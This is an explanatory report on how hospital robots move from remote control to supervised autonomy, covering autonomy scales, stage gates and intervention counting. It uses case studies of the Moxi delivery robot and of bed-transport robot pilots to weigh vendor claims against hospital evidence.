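# Moving hospital robots from remote control to autonomy: staged deployment, human oversight and clinical safety evidence

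## How hospital robots are controlled and how control is handed over

A hospital robot is a machine that moves around or acts on its surroundings to do a job in a hospital, with anywhere from no autonomy to a great deal. *On Healthcare Robots* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021) sorts these robots by purpose. Surgical robots support surgeons during operations. Socially assistive robots help people through conversation and company, as does Robin, a companion robot run partly by remote operators. Physically assistive robots, including exoskeletons and lifting aids, support or move the body. Service robots do work for the hospital and its staff, such as disinfecting rooms, showing a distant doctor on a bedside screen, or carrying supplies, as the delivery robot Moxi does.

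Hospitals want robots mainly because they are short of staff. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Nursing Robots Can Reduce Nursing Workload in General Adult Wards*, cite a forecast that the world will lack up to 4.6 million nurses by 2030. They also timed the direct care of 7,073 patients in six Chinese hospitals and found that 62% of nursing time went on 26 tasks for which someone has designed a robot. That is an upper limit on the time robots could save, because it covers all the time spent on each task and includes prototypes and patents. Only 15.6% of the 199 reports behind the figure concerned robots already in use, although the first delivery robots for wards went on sale in 1990. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* notes that long trials in working hospitals are also rare.

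### One errand under four kinds of control

In *Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments*, Valner, Masnavi and colleagues (2022) used a wheeled robot for a routine errand at Tartu University Hospital in Estonia, taking a blood sample from intensive care to the laboratory. The route led through two semi-automatic doors and along a narrow, busy hallway to a window at the laboratory.

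In *teleoperation*, a person at a distance controls the robot's movements or speech directly. For example, a porter could steer the robot with a joystick while watching its camera feed. Yip and Das (2017), in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery*, call this direct control and give the example of the da Vinci surgical system, whose instruments follow the hands of a surgeon at a console. The Tartu team also teleoperated their robot, but only to map the building before the deliveries began.

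In *shared control*, the person and the robot each control part of the same task at the same time. The Steady Hand robot for eye surgery, which Yip and Das describe, lets the surgeon guide the instrument while the machine applies a counteracting force that damps tremor. For a robot on an errand, the sharing can be a weighted average. Darvish, Penco and colleagues (2023), in *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots*, give a common form:

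u* = (1 − α)u + αr, with α = max(0, 1 − d/D)

Here u is the operator's command, r is the software's command, and u* is the command the robot carries out. The weight α is the software's confidence that it has correctly inferred the operator's goal. It depends on d, the remaining distance to that goal, and D, the distance beyond which confidence is zero. Suppose D is ten metres and the software has inferred that the porter is heading for the laboratory window. At eight metres the software supplies a fifth of the command, and at two metres it supplies four fifths. Distance is a crude sign of intention, though, and a porter who means to pass near the window would feel the robot pull towards it. Darvish and colleagues also describe a safeguarded variant, in which the operator has full control until the software detects a hazard and overrides the command.

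In *supervised autonomy*, the robot does the task itself while a person watches or is on call to intervene. The Tartu deliveries worked roughly this way. A medical worker put the samples in the robot's bin and confirmed on a touchscreen. Fleet-management software then sent the robot its destinations and opened the doors, and the robot drove down the right-hand side of the hallway, steering round people. At the laboratory, a worker took the samples out and confirmed again, and the robot then drove back to intensive care and waited. One supervisor can look after several robots. Darvish and colleagues mention a shopping-mall trial in which an operator monitored a group of robots and rarely took direct control.

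*Full autonomy* would mean that nobody watches the robot and nobody is on call. The robot would have to pick up the tube, get through every door, deal with anything in its way and hand the tube in. The Tartu robot could not do all of this. Staff loaded and unloaded it, and laboratory workers had to leave their room to do so. The fleet software could not detect a crowded hallway and make the robot wait for it to clear. Small motors opened the doors by swiping a key card or triggering a sensor, but the motors ran out of power. In *Collaborative Robotics, Mobile Platforms, and Total Laboratory Automation in Clinical Diagnostics*, Mukherjee, Lambert and colleagues (2026) summarise a more recent pilot at the Mayo Clinic, in which a robot carried specimens between two laboratory areas without a human escort. An unescorted robot may still have someone on call, and Mukherjee and colleagues warn that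 much of the evidence on such robots comes from pilots and vendors' own case studies.

### A scale of six levels

*Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) proposed six levels of automation for medical robots. The field had no standard levels at the time, although carmakers already had them for driving.

| Level | Name | Who does what | Example from Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
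| 0 | No autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | Teleoperated surgical robot |
| 1 | Robot assistance | The person has continuous control and the robot guides or assists | Surgical robot with software boundaries that constrain the tool |
| 2 | Task autonomy | The person starts a specific task and the robot carries it out | Suturing where the surgeon has indicated |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The robot generates strategies and the person selects or approves one | Powered leg prosthesis that adjusts when it senses the wearer's wish to move |
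| 4 | High autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" that operates under an attending surgeon |
| 5 | Full autonomy | The robot needs no human | A robot that performs an entire operation |

The step from Level 1 to Level 2 changes a worker's day most, because control goes from continuous to discrete, so the worker gives an instruction and then waits. By this standard, the Tartu robot was at Level 2. Yang and colleagues consider Level 5 surgery science fiction.

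Later writers have used the level numbers loosely, so a hospital can learn little from a robot's level without knowing which scale it comes from. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, reviewed US Food and Drug Administration records from 2015 to 2023 and found 49 surgical robots: 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. Their version of the scale starts at 1, so they put a robot under the surgeon's complete control at Level 1, where Yang and colleagues would have put it at 0. They also rate a robot that mills bone to a plan as Level 3, while *Surgery 4.0* rates the same kind of milling as Level 4.

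Even when autonomy levels are applied consistently, they leave out much about how a robot is used. Yang and colleagues noted that Level 3 poses different problems in a home-help robot than in a surgical one, and Lee and colleagues add that risk depends on the procedure. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, describes autonomy by four functions instead of a single scale: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. On the blood-sample errand, software might generate three routes and a porter might select one, then monitor the robot as it drives. Unlike the label "Level 2", this description shows that the porter is responsible for noticing trouble.

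### Does more autonomy mean less oversight?

Yang and colleagues wrote of "decreasing human oversight" at higher levels of autonomy, and expected the risk of harmful malfunction to rise as oversight decreased. Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *A human in the loop in surgery automation*, object to the phrase. They argue that oversight means supervision, and that a surgeon who stops cutting and starts watching a robot cut supervises more than before while performing less of the operation. Support staff are also still needed to position the patient and prepare the places where the instruments enter the body. They also argue that hospitals can hardly reduce supervision if they want automation to be safe, because surgical robots have lost power during operations and dropped pieces of instruments into patients.

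This disagreement is partly about terminology. Yang and colleagues still have a doctor supervising at Level 4, and both groups agree that the human's job moves from doing to watching. They disagree about how closely the human must watch. Yang and colleagues allow that a Level 3 surgical robot can perform a task "without close oversight", whereas Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues think that safety does not allow any reduction in supervision. Neither paper measured how much supervision staff actually give. The objection is still a useful warning to anyone expecting savings, because a robot that needs less manual control does not necessarily need fewer staff.

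### What can change, and in what order

A hospital can make a robot more autonomous in several ways, and it does not have to use them all at once.

A hospital can introduce a robot in stages by changing its autonomy, task, location, the patients it encounters or how closely it is supervised. A porter may drive the robot at first and later only supervise it. Its task can widen from carrying clean linen to carrying blood samples. The Tartu team recommends testing in simulation, then in a similar building and only then in the hospital itself. The type of patient matters because a confused patient may not step aside for a robot as an alert adult would. Supervision can also loosen while everything else stays the same. For example, the person who walked beside the robot may move to a desk with a camera feed and later just carry a phone.

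Advancing a robot in one respect, such as its surroundings, can invalidate evidence collected about another, such as its autonomy. A year of trouble-free deliveries in an office corridor is little evidence that a robot will be safe in a dementia ward. *ARC*, a proposal from the company Wybe Labs (Eide and Holt, 2026), sets out a permit system designed around this problem. Each permission covers one robot, one kind of task and one site, so the same robot may hold several permissions at different levels. Separate scales rate its autonomy, its contact with people, its surroundings and the way its software learns after installation. The last scale matters because a robot that keeps learning may no longer behave as it did when the hospital tested it. No separate scale covers the type of patient, but any harm to a vulnerable person counts as an incident of the most serious class.

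The scheme also limits autonomy for two kinds of task. Robots that physically assist people may act only under live supervision, and robots used in clinical procedures on the body may only assist a professional. The second limit would exclude Aletta, an autonomous blood-drawing robot, however well it performed, which fits poorly with the designers' name for the scheme, "earned autonomy". The evidence for this limit is also thin, because Eide and Holt base both limits on a study of how older people perceive social robots. Other recent work is also cautious, but less strict. The *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (2026) predicts that autonomy will arrive task by task, with robots carrying out limited parts of an operation under a surgeon's supervision. In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026), permission grows only as evidence accumulates,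 and supervision continues even at the highest stage.

### The vocabulary of handing over

*Operating conditions* are the stated places, tasks, patients and circumstances in which the robot may act by itself. A hospital might let its sample-delivery robot travel alone only on the ground floor, during the day and with sealed containers.

An *intervention* is any occasion when a person corrects, helps, stops or replaces the robot. A nurse who pushes a stalled robot away from a lift has intervened, even if nobody records it. A *takeover* is an intervention in which control passes from the robot to a person during a task. For example, an operator sees on the camera that a bed is blocking the corridor, takes the controls and steers the robot round it.

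*Fallback* is what the robot does when it cannot continue, such as stopping, calling an operator or handing the task to staff. If the laboratory door stays shut, the sample robot might ring the porters' desk and wait. Eide and Holt prescribe a fixed order in which the robot secures whatever it is holding, announces its status, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the responsible person and waits.

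A *safe state* is a condition the robot can enter in which it poses no unacceptable risk. What counts as safe depends on the task. A robot that carries samples is safe when parked against a wall, but a surgical robot that freezes with an instrument inside a patient may not be. Even a delivery robot can stop in the wrong place. Valner and colleagues note that staff must be able to stop a robot and move it out of the way, which is harder when the robot is heavy.

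A *stage gate* is a criterion, fixed in advance, that a robot must meet before it gets more autonomy or wider use. In Eide and Holt's example, a robot that delivers meals in a care home must complete 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours before its supervision is loosened. It must also follow the fallback procedure at least 98% of the time and have no unresolved serious incidents.

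That gate's limit of 0.25 interventions per 100 hours allows only one intervention in 400 hours. If interventions happen at random and at a steady rate, a robot that needs help twice as often as the limit allows would still pass about two times in five. The count excludes interventions that the robot's behaviour did not cause, so someone has to judge the cause of each one. Eide and Holt say they have not validated these thresholds. A hospital that used them would need longer records to provide strong evidence for a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

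### What robots did in the first months of COVID-19

For *Applications of Robots for COVID-19 Response*, Murphy, Gandudi and Adams (2020) searched the press, social media and scientific literature from late March to early July 2020 and found 203 instances of robots being used, across 33 countries. People teleoperated the robot in 105 instances, the robot was automated in 74, and a person could delegate part of a mission to it in 24.

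Only 46 of the 203 instances belonged to clinical care, and 84 involved drones, many of them in police work, so these figures do not describe hospitals alone. Within clinical care, the largest group was doctors and nurses seeing patients through a robot, with 16 instances, followed by disinfection with 13 and the delivery of prescriptions and meals with 11. The searches were in English, and press reports are more likely to cover new uses than a disinfecting machine that has run for years.

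The partly autonomous robots had what Murphy and colleagues call hidden manpower costs. Someone wheeled the disinfecting robot into the room before it started. A meal robot stopped at the patient's door, and if the patient was too weak to fetch the tray, a nurse carried it in. The robots could save time and keep staff away from infection, but people still had to do part of the work.

Murphy and colleagues also separate two reasons for having an operator. In some uses, the operator handles what the robot's software can't, and better software might remove that need. In others, the robot exists to let someone be present remotely, as when a doctor examines a patient from another room or a family visits a relative in isolation. They count nine of the 17 kinds of use that involved teleoperation in this second group, though their conclusion gives seven. Better software could make these robots easier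 to drive, but the service would still require a person.

Their lists show how hard the line is to draw. Three of those nine uses, including receiving patients and visitors, are also among six for which they name autonomy as the ultimate goal, because automated versions were already in use. A receptionist on a screen may have to reassure a frightened visitor or only ask for a name and date of birth, and software can take over the second task much more easily than the first.

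## Moxi: a delivery robot in busy hospital corridors

Moxi is a wheeled robot with one arm that carries medicines, laboratory samples and supplies around American hospitals. Diligent Robotics of Austin, Texas, makes it and charges hospitals to use it. In January 2026, Serve Robotics, which runs food-delivery robots on city pavements, agreed to buy Diligent for $29 million. Serve Robotics (2026) reported that the fleet had nearly 100 robots in more than 25 hospitals and had completed over 1.25 million deliveries. It expected each hospital to bring in $200,000 to $400,000 a year.

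Those figures come from the seller and count completed deliveries. Serve calls the deliveries "autonomous" but doesn't say how many needed a person's help. A delivery may still be counted if the robot waited at a lift until a passing nurse pressed the button.

### One delivery from request to handover

Hospitals move most items on regular rounds, and Diligent built Moxi for the errands in between. In *Interview with Andrea Thomaz (co-founder of Diligent Robotics)* (Roberts, 2022), Thomaz, the company's chief executive, gives two examples: a nurse fetches a wound-dressing kit so that a patient can go home, or a pharmacy technician stops work to carry an infusion to a cancer patient because the medicine round has already gone.

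With Moxi, the nurse or technician requests a delivery instead. Staff interact with the robot mostly through a tablet. It speaks only a limited set of fixed phrases because Thomaz did not want people to think it more intelligent than it is.

Someone then has to load Moxi. The trial robots of 2018 and 2019 had open containers, which limited what hospitals would let them carry, since nobody could tell who had taken something out. Moxi now has locked compartments that open only for a badge with the right permission. It uses its arm for doors and lifts. Vivian Chu, who founded the company with Thomaz, said in the podcast interview *AI-Hybrid Automation with a Deployed Mobile Manipulation Robot* (Beretta, 2025) that they had wanted to start with more dexterous work. They changed their minds after trials on the wards. A robot that could work in the supply room would still have to reach the rest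 of the hospital, so they worked on driving first.

The loaded robot travels along corridors where beds, wheelchairs and pallets stand in different places every day, and its software has a set of behaviours for blocked routes. It opens doors using badge readers and pressure plates. In August 2025, Chu said the fleet was making 30,000 deliveries and going through more than 200,000 doors a month, or about seven doors per delivery. Every hospital mounts its readers and plates differently. One had put a door plate under a hand-sanitiser dispenser, so the engineers had to work out what the robot should do if it set off the dispenser.

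Chu said that a robot in this setting must be right 99% or 99.9% of the time. If 1% of door openings failed, about one delivery in 15 would encounter a door that didn't open, and the fleet would have about 2,000 failures a month, compared with 200 at a 0.1% failure rate. Chu did not say which level of reliability Moxi achieves.

Lifts are harder still, because the robot has to call one, work out which car has arrived, get in among the passengers and leave at the right floor. Diligent Robotics (2024) announced that the fleet had passed 100,000 autonomous lift rides, but again did not report how many attempts failed.

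At the destination, someone with a badge unlocks the compartment and takes the items out. CBS News' *Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries* describes one round at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. Moxi dropped off toiletries at a patient's room, collected laboratory samples, displayed a heart in its eyes to signal that it had finished, and called a lift to return to the supply room. Diligent classes such errands as non-patient-facing, which is relevant to which rules apply to the robot. Patients do meet Moxi, though, and one at Cedars-Sinai asked whether it could come back and say hello after her surgery.

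### Who helps when the robot gets stuck

Moxi works under what the previous section called supervised autonomy, though outsiders can learn little about the people on call. Chu described its software as a hybrid of newer learned models and older, hand-built methods. When something goes wrong with a learned model, the robot can fall back on the older method, which works but needs "a little bit more remote support from our team". She did not explain what this support involves.

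Diligent's audited accounts for 2025, published in Serve Robotics' *Form 8-K/A*, list a "remote operating center" and field services among the direct labour costs of the robot service. A Diligent job advert, *Customer Support Specialist*, describes a Robot Operations Center whose staff take and make calls and give nurses real-time updates. Diligent Robotics' *Technical Support Specialist* (2026) shows that the company was still hiring people to support robots in hospitals in August 2026. These documents don't show whether the remote staff can steer Moxi themselves or can only restart its software and phone someone nearby.

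In its *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2025, Serve Robotics describes remote supervisors who watch its pavement robots over video and help at road crossings or when a robot cannot get past something. It writes only that Moxi robots "operate autonomously" in hospitals. Serve also acknowledges that all automated delivery robots still need people for loading, unloading, maintenance and remote supervision.

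Neither company appears to have published an intervention rate for Moxi, and the accounts are not detailed enough for an outsider to estimate one. Diligent earned $9.0 million in 2025 and spent $10.4 million on providing the service, excluding research, sales and management costs. At Chu's figure of 30,000 deliveries a month, that is about $25 of income and $29 of cost per delivery. Depreciation on all the company's equipment was $2.5 million, so most of the cost must have been people, data and software, but the accounts do not list the remote centre's wages separately.

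Ward staff help too, and their time does not appear in the maker's accounts. In Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, Laurel Riek, a University of California San Diego researcher who studies how people work with robots, said that workers may, for example, have to charge the robot's batteries or rescue it when it gets stuck. This work is one of the hidden manpower costs that Murphy and colleagues described, and a hospital can easily overlook it when each rescue takes only a couple of minutes.

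### Does each delivery save 24 minutes?

In The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026), Omkar Kulkarni, head of innovation at Children's Hospital Los Angeles, credits Moxi with making more than 40,000 deliveries there and sparing staff over 16,000 hours of carrying supplies and medicines. By those figures, each delivery would have saved about 24 minutes on average.

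That is close to the 20 minutes of walking per trip that Chu mentioned, but Chu was speaking for the maker, and the hospital may have started from a similar estimate. PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* describes a medical assistant at Hancock Health in Indiana who made 10 to 15 trips a day to the laboratory and spent at least 90 minutes on them, which is roughly six to nine minutes a trip. This figure comes from another robot company, which had no reason to make the walks sound short. Walks in Los Angeles may well be longer, but at six to nine minutes each, 40,000 deliveries would have saved 4,000 to 6,000 hours.

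The larger difficulty is that a robot delivery does not always replace a separate walk by staff. Chu told Beretta about a hospital with six robots where staff used to let samples build up before one person took them all to the laboratory. Now the robots carry samples down as nurses collect them. Results come back sooner, which benefits patients, but the saving in staff time is smaller than the number of deliveries suggests. If one person used to carry five samples on a 24-minute walk, five robot deliveries save 24 minutes in total rather than two hours.

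Hospitals should also subtract the time that staff spend helping the robot. If one delivery in ten needs ten minutes of a nurse's help, the average is one minute per delivery. That hardly matters if each delivery saves 24 minutes, but it is a sixth of the benefit if each saves six. Kulkarni did not explain in the statement how the hospital calculated the hours saved. The simplest check would be to measure how long staff spend walking before and after the robots arrive.

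Serve warns investors in its annual report that the benefits of its products "have not been substantiated through long-term trials or use". This is consistent with the public evidence on Moxi, although companies write such warnings broadly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

### The withdrawal at MultiCare

MultiCare, which runs 13 hospitals in Washington state, had 14 Moxi robots in five of them at the peak of its trial. Good Samaritan Hospital in Puyallup introduced the robot in the summer of 2023 and removed it in July 2024. Tacoma General did the same in August 2025, when managers told staff by email that use of the robots had not been extensive. Most of what is public about the trial comes from Proof News, which interviewed nurses at both hospitals.

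Atalia Lapkin, an intensive-care nurse at Good Samaritan, said that Moxi often lost its way in the corridors and called for help when it had to press a lift button. It went back and forth in front of the lifts because it could not determine which one to take. If something blocked its charging point, it spun in circles. The nurses joked that the labour-saving machine took up a person's whole time, because it eventually needed a handler to walk with it.

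Lapkin and her colleagues would not give Moxi blood samples. They feared it would get lost between floors and reach the laboratory too late, and they would have to discard the sample and start again while a critically ill patient waited. A few failures would be enough to put nurses off. A robot that arrives late one time in 20 can still deliver bed linen, but it is too unreliable for urgent blood, especially in a hospital where pneumatic tubes already carry small items between floors. Another nurse at Good Samaritan said staff used Moxi to send sweets to other floors more than for anything else.

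At Tacoma General, a nurse described how Moxi followed a colleague into a lift and wedged her into a corner. She had to ride up to the robot's floor, wait for it to get out and travel back down. Chu had stressed to Beretta that Moxi's arm is safe to bump into, because it has a force sensor in every joint and its makers originally designed it for wheelchairs. That protects people from a blow but does not help someone whose way out is blocked by a 300-pound robot. Standing still is therefore unsafe for a robot in a lift if there is a person behind it. A log of collisions might not show that anything had gone wrong.

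Thomaz replied that MultiCare was an important early partner that helped Diligent refine how the robot uses lifts, and that the company kept engineers on site for an extended period. Some of the handlers may therefore have been engineers working on an unfinished product, although Proof News does not identify their employer. This defence is more convincing for Good Samaritan than for Tacoma General, which kept its robots for another year. By the end, the nurses who spoke to Proof News had almost completely stopped using them. Thomaz also argued that tubes suit small, urgent items, while Moxi carries bulkier loads and makes several stops. That is reasonable, but Diligent also promotes the robot for laboratory samples, which are often small and urgent.

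The evidence against Moxi is also thin. Proof News quotes a handful of nurses from two of the five hospitals, some of them anonymously, and gives no records of failed deliveries. The robots reached Good Samaritan during contract negotiations in which overworked nurses were asking for more staff. Ruth Gelbach, a nurse there, took the spending on robots as a sign that the hospital valued the nurses less, and their union later published a mock obituary for Moxi. Nurses who resent the robot may still be right about the lifts, but the dispute makes it harder to know how often it failed. Stephanie Jesso, an engineering researcher at Binghamton University, examined Reddit posts and found that all 19 users with direct experience of Moxi disliked it, though people with complaints are the most likely to post.

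Managers elsewhere are more positive about Moxi. CBS News reports that Rochester Regional Health in New York has used Moxi since 2023 and now runs eight, while Cedars-Sinai has three after two years. These managers brought the robots in, however, and Thomaz told Roberts that Cedars-Sinai had also invested in Diligent by 2022. At Children's Hospital Los Angeles, use grew by more than 10% in the second quarter of 2026, which suggests that staff there don't find the robot a burden. Proof News contacted 14 hospitals that had taken Moxi; five confirmed that they still used it, and the others did not respond.

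Moxi seems to work well enough in some hospitals but not in others, and nobody has published a comparison that explains why. Ross Koppel, who studies medical informatics at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested to Proof News that layout matters, because many hospitals are made up of different buildings joined by long corridors, lifts and stairs. If he is right, good results in one hospital are only weak evidence that the robot will work well in another.

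### What nurses expect before a robot arrives

Tan, Chan and Taye (2026), in *Inpatient Nurses’ Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots*, interviewed 16 nurses at a public hospital in Singapore that had tried assistive robots only in small pilots. None used robots routinely, so the study covers their expectations and is not evidence of how Moxi or any other robot performs. It is still useful here because the nurses raised some of the same problems as nurses at Good Samaritan, who were working with Moxi when the interviews took place, between October 2023 and June 2024.

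Most of the Singapore nurses liked the idea of a robot. They hoped it would help them lift and turn patients and handle simple requests, such as for a glass of water. But one asked whether it would be "a helping hand or extra workload for us". Others worried that it would malfunction, and one said that nurses must know how to override it and take over. Nurses also questioned whether an expensive machine that did little would be worth keeping. The participants were all women aged 21 to 32, and all but one had five years' experience or less, so older nurses might answer differently.

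They wanted training in working hours, small pilots before any wider use and quick technical support. One nurse advised giving staff time to get used to how reliable the robot is. That advice assumes the robot is reliable from the start. At MultiCare, nurses learned to avoid Moxi during their first months with it, and a later software update alone would not have persuaded them to use it again. A hospital could reduce this risk with a stage gate, for example by keeping the robot on linen and toiletries until it has completed a set number of trips without help, then offering it for blood samples.

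### Moxi 2.0

Diligent began sending Moxi 2.0 to hospitals in August 2026. Diligent Robotics (2026) states that the new version interprets its surroundings 10 to 15 times faster than its predecessor and runs for up to nine hours on a charge and 18 hours a day. Thomaz acknowledged that the first version often had to move conservatively to stay safe around people. Faster perception should help the robot handle moving crowds and closing lift doors, but it may help less when the robot is lost or its charging point is blocked.

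Diligent also promises "improved autonomy and recovery", meaning that Moxi can resolve more situations by itself, but it gives no figure for either version. The claim will be hard to test at a single point in time because the company trains the control software on data from the whole fleet and will keep updating it.

One change in Moxi 2.0 addresses poor hospital Wi-Fi, which surprised both founders. Chu described basements and dead spots where a robot loses its connection. According to The Robot Report, all of Moxi 2.0's safety and autonomy functions run on the robot itself, so it can finish a delivery without Wi-Fi, and it can use the mobile network as a backup. A robot that relied on a distant computer to detect people could fail to stop in a dead spot. Moxi still needs a connection to get help from the operations centre. If it gets stuck in a basement with no Wi-Fi or mobile signal, it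 can stay still, but someone in the building has to find it.

### What would show that it needs less help

To show that Moxi 2.0 needs less help than the first version, Diligent would have to publish how often people help each one on the same routes. The count should include help from remote staff, field engineers and ward staff. If it covered only the operations centre, a fall in calls could mean that the robot works better on its own, or that nurses have learned to push it out of the lift themselves. Diligent should also report how many minutes people spend helping, since a remote restart and an hour's escort would each count as one intervention.

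The mix of deliveries also affects comparisons between versions of the robot. If nurses stop trusting a robot with blood and send sweets instead, its failures matter less and may become rarer, even though the robot has not improved. A fair comparison would therefore use both versions in the same hospital, assign deliveries to them at random and record which deliveries staff still chose to make themselves.

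Such a study could be small. If the first version needs help on 5% of deliveries and the new one on 2.5%, about 900 deliveries with each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Chu's figures work out to about 300 deliveries per robot per month, so three robots running each version could finish in a month. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 5% to 4%, would take about 6,700 deliveries with each version. The real numbers would be somewhat higher because failures cluster at particular doors and lifts, but a fleet that makes 30,000 deliveries a month could make that many quickly. Diligent already tracks how long each delivery takes, according to Chu, so it probably has much of the data.

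Estimating how often rare events happen requires far longer records. If Moxi 2.0 made 6,700 deliveries without trapping anyone in a lift, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 2,200 deliveries, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, the present fleet would trap 13 people a month.

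## Robots that move beds and patients

A robot that tows a hospital bed has to get through the same doors, lifts and crowds as a delivery robot such as Moxi, but its load is much larger and may include a person. David Crabb, an emergency doctor who founded the Florida company Rovex in 2024, said a single hospital makes 20,000 to 30,000 patient transports a month (Tracy, *BayCare partners with Rovex to test robots tasked with moving equipment*). Developers have mostly started by moving empty beds.

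### Rovex at Morton Plant Hospital

Rovex's robot tows an ordinary stretcher, wheelchair or bed by gripping its swivelling wheels, so a hospital can keep its existing beds. Crabb told Mitchell that the company went through four or five versions of the gripping mechanism (*Rovex and Sphaira pioneer autonomous patient transport*, 2026). Mitchell invests in robotics companies, and the column is based mostly on what founders said.

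In April 2026, Rovex and the hospital group BayCare began a pilot of about seven months at Morton Plant Hospital in Clearwater, Florida. BayCare (2026) said the robot would not carry patients during the pilot. The first phase consisted of mapping the building and studying how staff move people and equipment around it. In the next phase, the robot was to move empty stretchers. Crabb said that testing would start in a controlled area and spread to busier ones, and that Rovex's own staff would be the main operators on site (Demaitre, 2026, *Rovex and BayCare partner to explore in-hospital transport robots*). Carrying patients remains a long-term goal.

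Once the stretcher tests begin, the robot moves through increasingly busy corridors, but the stretchers stay empty and the maker's staff stay close. This makes the results easier to interpret, because a rise in failures probably comes from the busier corridors. But Rovex and BayCare do not appear to have published the criteria for moving from one phase to the next, so outsiders can't tell whether the pilot has stage gates or only a timetable. The tests also provide little evidence of how often ordinary porters would have to help, because the maker's operators stay beside the robot.

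The two partners emphasise different benefits. Craig Anderson, BayCare's vice president of innovation, told Tracy that the robot could save staff time by fetching empty stretchers and wheelchairs, and that BayCare wants its staff with patients "at all times". If someone has to walk beside every occupied stretcher, a robot that tows it saves little time, so most of the hours saved may come from empty trips, which are also the safest. Sparing porters the pushing could still reduce injuries, since Crabb says they have one of the highest injury rates of any job in the United States.

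### NEURA's bed robot

On 30 September 2026, the German company NEURA Robotics launched a robot that moves only empty hospital beds, which it leases for a fixed monthly fee, PYMNTS reports. NEURA checks the robot against each hospital's floor plan, which can show whether a bed will fit round a corner or into a lift, but not movable obstacles such as a linen trolley that stands outside the lift every morning. Rovex's study of daily movements should catch more of these obstacles.

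NEURA projects that one robot will free more than 1,300 staff hours a year, or about three and a half hours a day. If a porter takes ten minutes to move a bed, the robot would have to move about 21 beds every day of the year. As with Moxi, the saving may be smaller than projected, because a porter who takes a patient upstairs may bring an empty bed back on the same trip.

### What changes when someone is in the bed

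Transport harms some patients even when people do all the pushing. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety incidents during intrahospital transport of hemodialysis patients in China*, counted 268 recorded incidents in 135,459 transports, or about one in 500. The true rate is probably higher, because units with quality checks reported more incidents, which suggests that other units miss some. Li and colleagues also asked 3,232 nurses what kinds of incident they had experienced. Of these nurses, 61% reported equipment problems, including blocked or disconnected tubes and lack of power, 45% reported patient accidents such as falls, and 42% reported oxygen problems, such as a supply running out.

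Moving an empty bed avoids some risks of moving a patient, such as a drip line catching on a door handle or the patient climbing over the rail. Only two of the nurses surveyed reported faults in lifts, wheelchairs and similar equipment, although the questionnaire may not have prompted them to. Robots have far more trouble with doors and lifts than the nurses reported, so using a robot might add new hazards without removing the existing ones.

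Braking also becomes a hazard when the bed carries a patient. A bed that stops from speed v within distance d has an average deceleration of v²/2d. At one metre per second, a slow walk, stopping within 25 centimetres requires 2 m/s², about a fifth of gravity. An empty bed can tolerate that, but a patient sitting up after hip surgery may slide or grab the rail. Halving the speed doubles the driving time but cuts the deceleration over the same distance to a quarter, which supports Crabb's view that a robot carrying patients can't move quickly.

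Longer journeys carry their own risk, because patients can deteriorate on the way. Travassos, Geres and colleagues (2019), in *Adverse events during in-hospital transport of critical patients in large hospital*, examined 1,559 transports in Brazil and found clinical events in 7.5% of them. Events were more likely on longer transports, though an event can also prolong a journey. *Intra-hospital transport of adult critically ill patients* covers 187 transports of patients on high-flow oxygen. Blood oxygen fell dangerously low in six of these transports, and patients needed a higher concentration of oxygen in 29. These patients were much sicker than anyone a robot would carry first. Still, even if a robot drove perfectly, someone would have to notice the change and turn up the oxygen.

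For the same reason, stopping may no longer be a safe state when a patient is in the bed. A robot that stops in a corridor with an empty bed is a nuisance until someone moves it. A patient stranded there may be far from a nurse and the wall oxygen supply, and the bed may block the team coming to help. In a stalled lift, the patient may also be out of reach and the robot out of contact while a portable oxygen cylinder runs down. The safe state for an occupied bed is therefore closer to being stopped with someone present who can treat the patient and push the bed by hand.

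Rovex fits its robot with an emergency stop button and an emergency release that lets staff move it out of the way. The release matters more when the robot is moving a patient, but it only works if someone is there and has room to use it, which may not be the case in a lift. As a precaution, the robot could wait outside until an escort is with it and the lift is working normally.

### What carries over from empty runs

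Trips with an empty bed are still good evidence about the building. If the robot loses its position outside radiology on one empty trip in 50, it will probably do so about as often with a patient. Records of which doors fail, how long the lift takes, where beds get stuck and how quickly help arrives should also apply to trips with patients, provided the route, hours and software stay the same.

A failure that is harmless with an empty bed can be dangerous with a patient in it. A ten-minute wait, for example, could endanger a patient on oxygen. Braking and grip results from empty beds only partly apply, because an occupied bed is heavier and its load can shift. The robot's model of its own size may also be wrong if a patient's arm hangs over the side or a drip stand rolls alongside. Tests with empty beds provide no evidence about fear, pain, loose tubes or a patient's deterioration.

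### Driverless wheelchairs and fixed destinations

Driverless wheelchairs already carry people, mostly under narrow operating conditions. *Autonomous Wheelchairs Deployment in Healthcare Facilities* (Guo and Shi, 2026) describes the service that the company WHILL runs at airports. Staff map the building and set the routes in advance, passengers board at a fixed station, and the chair drives along one stretch of the terminal before returning empty. Guo and Shi argue that these narrow conditions make such services reliable. With a few known destinations, engineers can test every route and keep checking it.

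Sphaira, which is developing a one-person shuttle with the Mayo Clinic, has also limited where its vehicle goes. Its chief executive, Janis Münch, told Mitchell that the shuttle stays in the main hallways, whereas an autonomous bed would have to enter every room. Münch also claims that one shuttle can replace two or three porters, a figure based on counting the people who staff the busy periods across several shifts. But a one-person shuttle can't carry three patients at once during the morning rush, and the saving disappears if a staff member has to walk with each patient.

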